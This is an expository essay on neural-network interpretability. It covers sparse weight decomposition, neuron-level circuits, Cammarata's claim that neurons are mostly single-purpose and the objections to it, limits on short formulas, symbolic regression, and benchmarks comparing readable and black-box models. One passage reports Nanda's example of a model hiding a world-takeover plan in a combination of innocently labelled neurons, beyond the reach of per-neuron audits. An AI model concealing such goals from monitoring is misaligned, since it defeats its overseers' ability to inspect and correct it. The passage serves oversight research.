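*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making connections sparse in networks that are already trained. The method approximates each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. This amounts to inserting a row of intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. For example, if four inputs each connect to the same four outputs with equal weight, a single intermediate unit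 can replace those 16 connections with eight. The method selects the connections that best reproduce the original matrix's outputs on sample text, up to a fixed number of connections.

Compared with transcoders and another decomposition at nearly equal prediction error, the method needed less than 1% of the data and typically fewer active connections to reach the same scores on two tests. One test measured whether the chosen units were enough to perform a task, and the other measured whether removing them harmed performance on it. The comparison covered GPT-2 and Qwen models with up to 27 billion weights.

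This could substitute for sparse training and take less compute, if the replacement computes what the original does. For a single matrix that is fairly plausible, because the replacement is fitted to the matrix's own outputs. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 matrices in the smallest GPT-2, they retrained the remaining connections to predict text, because small errors could build up from layer to layer. That objective rewards good predictions however the network makes them, so the retrained network could end up working differently from the original while its error stayed the same. Even when a unit has few connections, a person may not be able to say what it is for.

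### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

With all of these methods, people study the network through a second object. Using the network's own neurons would be simpler, but researchers had mostly given up on them because so many seemed to have several unrelated meanings.

One reason to expect neurons in MLP layers to be natural units is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether a task depends on only a few neurons. They used gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a small change in each neuron, to estimate each neuron's contribution, and kept the neurons with the largest contributions. By this measure, neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which require training a second network.

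On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues also studied the real version of the city task, in which the model must go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and altering those neurons changed the model's output. The false shortcut from Dallas to Austin would fail this kind of intervention.

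A small circuit can still be hard to read, because each of the 100 neurons could have ten other uses. The result also covers only MLP neurons, not attention layers. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says MLP layers are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need different tools for attention and for the channels that connect the layers.

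### "Neural networks are already clean"

Cammarata goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published on 15 October 2026. He argues that most neurons have one main job and that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, including some he had supplied himself. He calls this a working hypothesis, and a companion paper with the technical results was still to come.

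His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, the classifier that Gorton also studied. The neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and in 2020 Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues presented it as having unrelated meanings. He now thinks it detects a V shape. His reading can be tested on other pictures, and it seems to hold. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail.

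The same 2020 work included a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons, storing it there for later use. Cammarata says that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, so the signal isn't being stored. He knows of no other published circuit with the right form for such storage.

His experiments with new versions of InceptionV1 are better evidence than the reinterpretations. In the original, hardly any neurons in the last layer were interpretable. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same, and by his count 99–100% of them became easy to interpret. He then varied the size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a large network had several. They did not have the stranger mixtures we would expect if networks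 pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of capacity.

However, this experiment doesn't quite support leaving training alone, because the network became readable through changes to its design. Engineers developed those changes to help deep layers learn better, and the readability was unintended, but the result still suggests that readability depends on design.

#### What the percentages measure

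For language models, Cammarata relies on audits he calls preliminary. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he treats each side, or pole, separately. In Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and the Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 were interpretable. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of that model's neurons interpretable.

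With 500 neurons, chance would shift the 70% figure by only about four points, but the definition of "one main job" could shift it much more. Cammarata thinks that neurons grow like trees during training, adding branches to what they already detect, which he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron started with the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts such a neuron as having one job with offshoots, but predicting when it will be active still requires knowing all the branches.

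Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *I Can See Everything*, otherwise thinks well of the essay but warns that the increase from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The model, the tools and the standard all changed. The GPT-2 XL figures are at least for the same model, and they still show a large increase.

The percentages also depend on which activation strengths the auditor examines. Cammarata notes that weak activations tend to add related topics. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to his associates and to campaign hats. He considers this a minor complication, but weak activations could substantially affect what the network computes. If one neuron contributes 1 to a later signal and a thousand others each contribute 0.01 in the same direction, the weak ones together contribute ten times as much. The circuits of about 100 neurons suggest that a few strong contributions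 dominate on simple grammar, but this may not hold for everything a model does.

### Objections from other researchers

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of the examples still look mixed to him. Cammarata has since partly conceded the point on the most famous example. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October makes clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

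It is hard to know where to stop with this kind of reinterpretation. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter sympathetic to the essay, illustrates how a jumble can hide a pattern with an imaginary neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all of which come from Italy. But a clever person, or a language model given enough time, can find something in common among almost any four things. In the tests of single weights in dense networks, most descriptions that fitted the original text failed on new text, and labels for neurons could fail in the same way.

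Nanda also objects that even correct labels for individual neurons could miss what the neurons represent together. A neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks are both harmless, but the network could use the two together as a signal for something else, in his example a plan to take over the world. If each neuron's signal is either 0 or 1, a later unit that responds only when their sum exceeds 1.5 would be active only when both are on, and neither label would reveal this. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups.

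Cammarata's partial answer is that a combination has no effect unless something reads it. If a later neuron reads it, that neuron has its own label, and an auditor who labels the entire network will eventually reach it. He also thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one part, because every explanation has to fit the explanations around it. His answer works only if the later neuron's label describes how the network uses that neuron. It also leaves out combinations that act directly on the output, where the effects of many neurons add up without any single neuron reading them. Cammarata considers how much combinations matter an open question.

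Others object mainly to the scale of the claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a neuron's label describes when it is active, and most of a network's computation is in the connections.

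### Tests that could settle it

The claim about neurons is fairly easy to test. Researchers could draw neurons at random, fix the threshold for weak activations in advance, and have people or language models write a label for each neuron. They should mix in some fake neurons, each assembled from the strongest examples of several unrelated neurons. If the labellers find one main job in most of the fakes as well, the 90% figure reflects the labellers more than the network. The labels for real neurons would also have to predict activity on new text.

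Good labels would not show that sparse training is unnecessary, because its advocates want people to be able to follow the connections. The best comparison so far favours sparse training. In Drori's matched pair of small networks, a larger share of the nonzero weights had reliable descriptions in the sparse network than in the dense one. A fair test on neurons would use one method to extract circuits from both networks in such a pair, and count the units and connections in each circuit. It would then check whether a reader of each circuit can predict mistakes that the full network makes, as happened with the sparse network that counted brackets badly.

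The result could reverse at a different network size. Cammarata finds that larger dense networks have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, while Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping their larger sparse networks readable. Sparse training might work better for small networks that researchers build to study, and direct reading for large networks that people use. Testing this would require running the matched comparison at several sizes.

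## The case that some relations have no short formula

A small tree, a short theory or a circuit with few connections can be accurate only if the relation it describes is simple enough. Some researchers think many important relations are too complex for this. If they are right, an accurate model of them has to be complex, whatever penalty the designer adds to the training objective.

Leo Breiman held this view, although Rudin and Semenova use his Rashomon effect to argue for simple models. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) divides statisticians into two cultures. Most assume that a fairly simple equation plus random noise produced their data. The others, including Breiman, treat nature's mechanism as complex and partly unknowable, and judge a model by its predictions on new cases. Breiman's years as a consultant shaped his opinion. In one project, he tried to predict ozone levels in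 Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather measurements. He used linear regressions that included some squares and products of the measurements, but the project failed because the final model raised too many false alarms.

Breiman gives single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, in which perhaps 100 partly randomised trees vote on each case, get an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. In his tests, the single tree misclassified 12.4% of letters and the forest 3.4%. The error rates were 5.9% and 2.9% on breast cancer data, and 25.3% and 24.2% on diabetes data. He concludes that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and that it's best to get an accurate model first and try to understand it later.

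These results don't show that the relations themselves are complex. Breiman also reports that removing 2–3% of the training data can produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. A vote among many trees averages out this instability, so a forest can beat a single tree even on a simple relation. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. If the true boundary between two classes is a diagonal line, a tree that asks about one input at a time has to approximate it with a staircase, while a short linear formula can describe it exactly.

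### Knowledge that does not compress

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that most of the information in those weights comes from the world, and that much of the world can't be compressed.

Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody knows a comparably short way to evaluate a position in Go, and instruction books have largely failed to capture the game. Lillicrap and Kording think the useful rules of Go have a long tail, meaning that after a player has learned any small number of them, learning the rest would still improve their play considerably.

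Their other example is balloons. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that one famous song mentions red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a model has to store them separately. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects and many such facts about each.

The balloon example is weaker evidence against readable models than the Go example. An encyclopaedia is also very long and hard to compress, but people can check one entry without reading the others. People could therefore inspect a model made of separate facts one fact at a time, however long it was. In Go, the value of a stone depends on the stones around it and on fights elsewhere on the board, so the rules may not separate into entries.

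Even Go has a short description in one sense, because a short program could play it perfectly by trying every continuation to the end of the game. But that program would never finish, and Go has no known description that is short, accurate and quick to use.

Lillicrap and Kording accept that some subjects are simple, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. They also think somebody may one day find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly. Physicists have such a language for gases, whose temperature and pressure summarise the behaviour of countless atoms. It works because the atoms are interchangeable, unlike the units of a trained network.

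People who build readable networks share this worry. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people would need automated tools to understand them.

### Nearly all functions are incompressible

Mathematicians can prove that most functions have no short description in any language. Take the functions that accept ten yes/no inputs and return yes or no:

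1. Ten yes/no inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A function assigns an answer to each, so a table of 1,024 bits specifies it completely, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different functions.
2. In any fixed language, a description picks out at most one function.
3. There are 2⁰ + 2¹ + … + 2⁸⁹⁹ = 2⁹⁰⁰ − 1 strings of fewer than 900 bits, so descriptions under 900 bits cover fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ functions.
4. The share of functions with such a description is therefore less than 2⁹⁰⁰/2¹⁰²⁴, or one in 2¹²⁴.

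That is about one in 2 × 10³⁷. A different language changes which functions have short formulas, but it can't increase how many do. Even a 900-bit formula is only 12% shorter than the full table.

Allowing a description to be wrong on up to 102 of the 1,024 combinations, or about 10%, roughly halves the necessary length, but a typical function still needs hundreds of bits. Each description then covers every function that differs from its own in at most 102 places, which is fewer than 2⁴⁷⁹ functions. Descriptions under 500 bits therefore cover fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰ × 2⁴⁷⁹ = 2⁹⁷⁹ functions, or less than one in 2⁴⁵ of all possible functions.

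The same argument applies to circuits. Suppose a circuit has 55 gates, each with two inputs. There are 16 kinds of two-input gate, and each input can come from one of at most 64 places (the ten original inputs and the other 54 gates). Specifying a gate's kind and its two sources takes 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 bits, so the whole circuit takes 880 bits. This count also covers smaller circuits, because they can be padded with unused gates. Fewer than one in 2¹²⁴ of the functions therefore has a circuit of 55 gates or fewer. Parity is extremely unusual in needing only nine gates.

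Claude Shannon used this kind of counting in 1949 for circuits made of relays. Nearly all functions of n inputs need about 2ⁿ/n gates or more, which is roughly 36 million gates for 30 inputs.

### The world does not choose its relations at random

The obvious reply is that "nearly all functions" means nearly all functions drawn at random, and the relations found in nature aren't a random sample. Physical influences are mostly local, the same laws hold in different places, and many quantities depend directly on only a few others. Restrictions like these greatly reduce the number of possible functions. For example, there are 120 ways to choose three inputs out of ten, and 256 yes/no functions of three yes/no inputs. At most 30,720 functions of ten inputs therefore depend on only three of them, and 15 bits are enough to specify one.

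This reply defeats any argument that goes straight from the counting result to a claim about medicine or physics, but it doesn't show that the relations people care about are simple. Historical accidents, for instance, don't follow from short laws. The laws of physics are no practical help in working out which sounds mean "dog" in Hungarian, so a model of the language has to store them.

Short laws can also have complicated consequences, as in Go. Suppose every interaction in a cell follows a simple rule. A dose of a drug would still affect a patient's recovery through thousands of these interactions, most of which nobody measures. The relation among the few quantities in the patient's record may then have no short formula, even though each interaction has one.

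How simple a relation is therefore has to be settled case by case. Three claims are easy to confuse: that no formula exists using a chosen set of operations, that no short formula exists using any reasonable set, and that nobody has found a short formula yet.

### Familiar relations without simple formulas

The equation

x⁵ + x = a

has exactly one real solution x for every number a, because the left side always increases with x. For a = 3, the solution is about 1.133. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and roots are not enough for a formula that solves the general equation of the fifth degree, and they are not enough for this family either. Yet a computer can find x to many digits in a few steps, and a plot of x against a is a smooth rising curve. The equation itself is also a short, complete description of the relation. It just isn't a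 formula for x.

Astronomers have the same problem with two variables. To find where a planet is at a given time, they solve Kepler's equation,

M = E − e sin E

Here M is proportional to the time since the planet was closest to the sun, e measures how stretched the orbit is, and E is an angle that gives the planet's position. Joseph Liouville proved in the 1830s that no finite formula in the usual functions (powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms, sines and so on) gives E. But one can approximate E by starting with the guess E = M, calculating M + e sin E, using the result as the next guess, and repeating. Each round multiplies the error by at most e. For the Earth, e is about 0.0167, so after four rounds the error is at most about a billionth of a radian, or about 200 metres along its orbit.

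People can also add new functions to the language. Kepler's equation has an exact solution as an infinite sum of Bessel functions, which mathematicians named and tabulated because they kept turning up. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe such naming as a way scientists have made complex behaviour understandable. Giving the solution of x⁵ + x = a its own symbol would likewise make its formula one symbol long. This helps readers only if they learn how the new function behaves, which is worth the effort for a function that appears in many problems. Naming a function that appears in only one trained model would shorten the formula without helping anyone understand it.

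The international standard for the thermodynamic properties of water, IAPWS-95, gives the Helmholtz free energy as a function of density and temperature. One part of the formula describes water as an ideal gas. The other part corrects for how real water differs from an ideal gas, and it has 56 terms, each with a fitted coefficient in addition to any exponents. Wolfgang Wagner and Andreas Pruß developed the formula using an algorithm that selected these terms from a large bank of candidates.

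Van der Waals's equation of 1873 is much shorter. It corrects the ideal gas law with two constants, one for the attraction between molecules and one for their size. With the constants set to match water's critical temperature and pressure, above which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct, the equation gives a critical density of 197 kilograms per cubic metre. The measured value is 322. The equation explains why gases condense, and a student can follow it, but it is too inaccurate for designing a power station.

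IAPWS-95 is a compact formula compared with a table. Its 56 coefficients have about 14 digits each, or some 2,600 bits in total, while a table of 100 densities by 100 temperatures with 14-digit entries would take about 465,000 bits. But a person can't read the formula the way Rudin wants people to read a model. For example, nobody would notice from looking at the 56 terms that water is densest at about 4°C.

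Nobody has found a formula for water that is shorter than the 56-term one and equally accurate, but one may exist. Abel and Liouville, by contrast, proved that no formula exists in the operations they chose. Proofs that a particular relation has no short description at all are very rare. The counting argument shows that almost every function needs a large circuit, but for the specific functions that mathematicians have studied, the best proven lower bounds are only a few gates per input. A claim that some real relation has no short formula is therefore nearly always a guess, usually based on people having searched and failed.

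### Searching for formulas

Symbolic regression automates the search for a formula. It searches for both the form and the numbers, whereas ordinary regression only adjusts the numbers in a formula that someone has chosen. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as error + λ × complexity, where complexity can be the number of operators in the formula.

The most common method, genetic programming, imitates breeding. The program starts with random formulas, each stored as a tree with operators at the branching points and variables or numbers at the ends. It scores them on the data, swaps parts between the better ones, and repeats the process with the new formulas. Many programs return the best formula at each length, so the user can choose between a shorter formula and a more accurate one.

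An exhaustive search would be more reliable, but there are too many formulas to check. With four operations and three things to combine (x, y and a constant), there are about 31 million ways to write a formula with five operations and about 3 quadrillion with ten, though many of them are equivalent. Kahlmeyer and colleagues report that every known method recovers fewer formulas as the formulas get longer.

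#### How often the search fails

Researchers test these programs on data generated from known formulas. On one set of physics problems, earlier researchers reported that the program SymbolicRegression.jl recovered 26.7% of the formulas. In *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, Martinek (2025) accepted several correct ways of writing each formula, which raised the rate to 44.7%. Part of the reported failure therefore came from the scoring. Another program, TiSR, recovered 69.4% of the formulas but still missed about three in ten.

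Whether a method recovers an equation also depends on the equation's form. *Discovery under Hypothesis Redundancy* (2026) reports that genetic programming recovered 96% of 72 synthetic equations, but only 37% of 86 equations that benchmark designers had transformed. A language model alone recovered 71% of the first set and 12% of the second. Combining the two methods gave 99% and 34%.

Often, the search misses a formula that the program could express. In *Improving Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression* (2025), the widely used program PySR recovered x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x only 2% of the time, while three other programs always recovered it. *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (2026) compares different designs for finding formulas by gradient descent. One design always found one formula but never found a second, although it could represent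 both. Another design found the first formula 17% of the time and the second 99.6% of the time. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no short formula exists, especially if only one program has been tried.

Programs trained in advance on millions of formulas are fast but fragile. Kahlmeyer and colleagues gave three of them data from the formula x². The programs recovered the formula much less often when the inputs were outside the range used in training.

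A good fit doesn't prove that a formula is right either. When x is large and the data are slightly noisy, nobody can distinguish x² from x² + log x, although the extra term could matter to a scientist. The right formula for real data is usually unknown, so researchers can measure only how accurate the predictions are. By that measure, Billa and colleagues found that symbolic regression and explainable boosting machines were the leading interpretable methods on 137 real datasets with numerical outcomes. They excluded synthetic data partly because much of it comes from exact physics equations, which would have favoured programs that search for formulas. Symbolic regression can still do poorly on individual datasets. According to *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026), every run of the symbolic regression program PySR failed on one dataset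 about crime in the United States.

#### Formulas from inside a network

Penalising complexity inside a neural network can make the search for a formula easier. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) simulated small groups of particles that attracted or repelled one another, and trained a network to predict each particle's acceleration. For every pair of particles, one part of the network computes a "message", a list of 100 numbers. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another part converts the sum into an acceleration.

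Cranmer and colleagues added an L1 penalty on the messages, so that most of the 100 numbers stayed close to zero. They checked whether the few remaining numbers were combinations of the true forces. For gravity in two dimensions, the true forces explained 99% of the variation in the messages with the penalty and 0.4% without it. For electrically charged particles, the figure was only 0.4% even with the penalty, but it was 95% when they instead limited each message to two numbers, the number of dimensions in the simulation.

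Finally, they ran symbolic regression on the messages instead of the original data, which makes the search far smaller. If a relation consists of two unknown functions, and each could be any of a billion formulas, a direct search has to consider 10¹⁸ combinations. Once a network has learned the two functions separately, two searches of a billion formulas each are enough. The program recovered many, but not all, of the correct force laws.

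Cranmer and colleagues also used this method on a problem whose answer they didn't know. They took a simulation of 215,854 clumps of dark matter and tried to predict the density around each clump from the clumps nearby. The resulting formula has seven fitted constants and an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists designed by hand.

They then repeated the work without the densest 20% of clumps, and used those as a test:

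| Model | Error on training data | Error on the densest clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fitted the training data less well than the network but was much better on the new kind of case. This is good evidence that a short formula can capture a relation better than the network used to find it. The two give different answers outside the training data, so the formula doesn't describe the network there.

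The network's structure and the particle data made the problem much easier. The structure already assumes that the influences of separate objects add up, as forces do, and the data came from simulations with short laws. Designers have no comparable guide for dividing up the evaluation of a Go position or the meaning of a sentence.

### When a small tree can approximate a concept

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study when a small decision tree can approximate a concept, instead of looking for an exact formula. A concept here is a rule that sorts every possible case into yes or no. Given a concept and a fixed set of simple yes/no questions, they ask how many questions in a row the tree needs. They assume nothing about which cases are common, so the answer has to hold for every possible distribution of the data.

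Take a disk in the plane as the concept, so that points inside are "yes" and points outside are "no":

- If the tree may ask only whether a point lies to the left or right of a vertical line, it can't tell a point inside the disk from one directly above it. For some data, no tree of this kind comes close, however large it is.
- If the tree may use any straight line, some finite tree reaches any desired accuracy on any given data. But the data can crowd closer and closer to the edge of the disk, and the tree then needs more and more lines. No limit on its size holds for all data.
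- If no data fall in a thin ring just outside the disk, a polygon that fits inside the ring separates the two classes perfectly. For a ring whose width is 10% of the disk's radius, eight sides are enough, and for 1%, 23 sides. The tree asks about one side at a time.

Bressan and colleagues prove that only these three cases exist, provided that the questions come from a suitably limited family, such as straight lines. There is no intermediate case in which the tree has to grow slowly as the required accuracy increases. If the tree's depth has a limit that depends only on the required accuracy, then one fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and all data.

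The proof uses a majority vote. Suppose that for every distribution of the data, some tree that asks at most five questions about any case is right on at least 60% of cases. By a theorem from game theory, such trees can then be weighted so that, on each case, trees holding at least 60% of the weight are right. A limited number of trees drawn according to these weights is enough for the majority to be right. Joining them end to end makes one larger tree, whose depth doesn't depend on the accuracy required. The result also holds for other measures of complexity, including circuit size.

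A "fixed" size can still be large. Any function of ten yes/no inputs has a tree that asks about all ten, so even the incompressible ones fall into the favourable case. That tree is ten questions deep but can have 1,024 leaves. The polygon has the same problem in higher dimensions, because the number of sides needed to enclose a ball tightly grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Bressan and colleagues also leave open how to find the tree. The main lesson for designers from the theory is that a gap between the classes, or a better choice of questions, can matter more than allowing a bigger tree.

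### What people lose without a short formula

Without a short formula, the biggest loss is in predictions outside the range of the data. Kahlmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a cooling object. Under Newton's law of cooling, its temperature approaches room temperature along an exponential curve. A polynomial they fitted to the first 35 minutes matched those data very well but predicted that the object would later become colder than the room. A formula that PySR found from the same data gave sensible predictions for later times. People can often foresee this kind of error with a short formula because they can judge by inspection how a simple expression extrapolates, as Rowan and Doostan (2025) note in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*.

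Without a short formula, people also can't check a model by reading it. Anyone who knows some algebra can see that Newton's cooling formula gives the starting temperature at time zero and room temperature after a very long time. With a trained network, one has to calculate the answer for particular times and hope that the network behaves similarly at other times.

Scientists also derive new results from formulas, which they can do even when the formula is long. Engineers differentiate IAPWS-95 to get mutually consistent values for water's pressure, heat capacity and speed of sound. But its 56 terms don't explain why water behaves as it does. Rowan and Doostan argue that researchers too often treat a short equation as an explanation, when scientific understanding requires knowing the mechanism behind the terms. For example, Cranmer and colleagues could explain why nearby mass matters in their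 dark matter formula, but left other parts of the formula for later study.

Some scientists would give up accuracy to keep an explanation of the mechanism. Vinuesa and colleagues defend this by claiming that Kepler's ellipses were less accurate than Ptolemy's system, but Kepler's tables predicted the planets' positions much better than the older tables did. Copernicus is a better example, because his circular orbits around the sun weren't much more accurate than Ptolemy's system but made Kepler's discovery possible.

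### Checks that need no formula

People can plot a relation with one input as a curve, as they do for additive models, and a relation with two inputs as a heat map. For example, a plot of water's density against temperature makes the maximum near 4°C obvious. With such plots, people hardly need a formula to notice strange behaviour within the plotted range.

A plot covers only the points that the computer calculated, so an auditor also needs some guarantee about how the function behaves between them. One option is a limit on how steep the function can be. Suppose the input runs from 0 to 1, the auditor tests 100 evenly spaced points, and the slope never exceeds 5. Every input is then within about 0.005 of a tested point, so its output is within about 0.025 of the output at that point. Another option is monotonicity, which means that as the input rises, the output either never falls or never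 rises. The output between two tested points must then lie between the outputs at those points. A lender could require, for instance, that a higher income never raises the predicted risk of default, other things being equal.

Tests on a grid can reveal violations of such a condition, but they can't prove that it holds everywhere. To guarantee that, the designer has to build the condition into the model or prove it from the weights. For small networks, software can often prove it by calculating upper and lower bounds on every unit's activation, starting from the range of the inputs.

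The grid itself becomes useless as variables are added. With 100 points per variable:

| Variables | Points to test | Time at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 seconds |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |

A computer can test the trillion points, but a person can't look at them all. A coarser grid, with ten points for each of the six variables, needs only a million tests, but neighbouring points are 11% of the range apart. If a model behaved badly in a region that covers 5% of the range of each variable, the grid could miss the region entirely. A million random tests would have less than a 2% chance of hitting it, because it takes up only about one part in 64 million of the space.

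For this reason, the number of inputs can matter more to an auditor than the length of the formula. Bengio and colleagues allow a trained predictor for one mechanism as a last resort. People can still plot that predictor if the mechanism has one or two causes, but not if it has six. However, if a relation among six variables is a sum of functions of two variables each, there are only 15 pairs to plot, and 150,000 points cover them all at 10,000 per pair.

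## How much accuracy simple models give up

A readable model must lose accuracy when the relation it describes can't be stated briefly, but nobody can tell in advance how often that happens. Researchers therefore train readable and unreadable models on the same data and compare their errors. Nearly all of these comparisons use tabular data, where readable models are most likely to match the accuracy of unreadable ones.

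### Comparisons of readable models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all the models in a search that took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This means only that a readable model doesn't always have to predict worse; the gap could still be large on some of the datasets.

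In 2025, Jessica Doohan, Lucas Kook and Kevin Burke reviewed 143 papers that compared additive models with neural networks, on 430 datasets in total. Neither type was consistently better, although the networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs.

According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand had shown more than 15 years earlier that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Hand measured predictive power as improvement over always guessing the most common class, so a simple model that reaches 90% can still make noticeably more mistakes than the best model. If guessing is wrong on 40% of cases and the best model on 10%, a simple model with 90% of the improvement is wrong on 13%, which is 30% more mistakes than the best model makes.

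Billa and colleagues compared readable models only with one another, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. But accuracy depended a lot on which readable model they used. On the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, linear models did much worse than explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression. On the 79 datasets with yes/no outcomes, EBMs did slightly better than the rest and naive Bayes, a very simple probability model, did badly. The other models' results overlapped too much to rank them.

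Billa and colleagues also found that symbolic regression did worse relative to the other methods as the datasets grew. Longer searches didn't help, and the formulas stayed very short even when there was plenty of data. The researchers think the program penalised complexity too heavily, so it missed finer patterns that the extra data could have supported.

Other researchers have found a clear trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They scored the interpretability of each type of model by combining objective measures, such as the number of parameters, with subjective rankings. Among models that people can read directly, the more interpretable ones predicted significantly worse, but there was no such relationship among black boxes. This is consistent with Kruschel and colleagues' findings, because the best additive models could nearly match a black box while linear models, which are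 easier to read, fall well behind both.

### From rankings to errors

The most useful comparison for measuring the gap is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark whose maintainers keep its leaderboard up to date. They kept only the 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier studies that represented real prediction tasks and met their standards for quality and licensing. They tested 16 types of model, most of them with 200 random settings in addition to the default, and also averaged the predictions of several tuned versions of each model. The developers of EBMs supplied the range of settings to try for their method, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the EBM results.

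The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win on about 10 datasets for every one it loses. Ratings depend only on who wins, so Erickson and colleagues also report how much lower the error of the best method is on each dataset, averaged over all of them. These are the results for some of the tuned and averaged models:

| Model | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error is |
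|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, a sum of many decision trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% |

LightGBM resembles an EBM, but each of its trees can combine any number of inputs, so its predictions can't be reduced to a set of graphs. Its lead of 240 points over the EBM implies that it should win on about 80% of datasets, but the last column implies that its error is only about 7% lower. (If the EBM's error is 100, the best method's is about 86, and LightGBM's is about 93.) The EBM also does slightly better than the random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction in 2001, so some of the accuracy that once required a black box is now available in a readable model.

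The averaging makes the EBM look slightly better than it should. An average of additive models is still additive if the outcome is a number, but for yes/no outcomes, an average of probabilities is not exactly a sum of graphs. The average can also contain more pairs of inputs than any one of the models. With default settings, the EBM's figure is 16.0% instead of 14.4%.

#### Yes/no outcomes and numerical outcomes

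The average hides a big difference between two kinds of task. For yes/no outcomes, Erickson and colleagues measure how well a model ranks cases. For example, given one person who developed diabetes and one who didn't, the model gets the pair wrong if it assigns the higher risk to the person who didn't. Guessing gets half of these pairs wrong. For numerical outcomes, they use the root mean squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical error, with extra weight given to large ones.

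On 29 of the yes/no tasks, the EBM gets 0.4 percentage points more pairs wrong than LightGBM on average, with a median gap of 0.2 points. It is at least as good as LightGBM on ten of them and more than a point worse on three. On 12 of the tasks with numerical outcomes, its error is on average 12% higher than LightGBM's. The gap ranges from slightly below zero for medical expenses to 33% for the noise an aerofoil makes in an air stream.

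Some individual results are below. TabPFNv2 is a tabular foundation model, a type of network newer than most of the earlier comparisons.

| Task | Measure | EBM | LightGBM | TabPFNv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Pairs wrong | 16.0% | 16.3% | 16.1% |
| Repayment of home equity loans | Pairs wrong | 20.1% | 20.1% | 19.9% |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | Pairs wrong | 3.6% | 4.3% | 1.9% |
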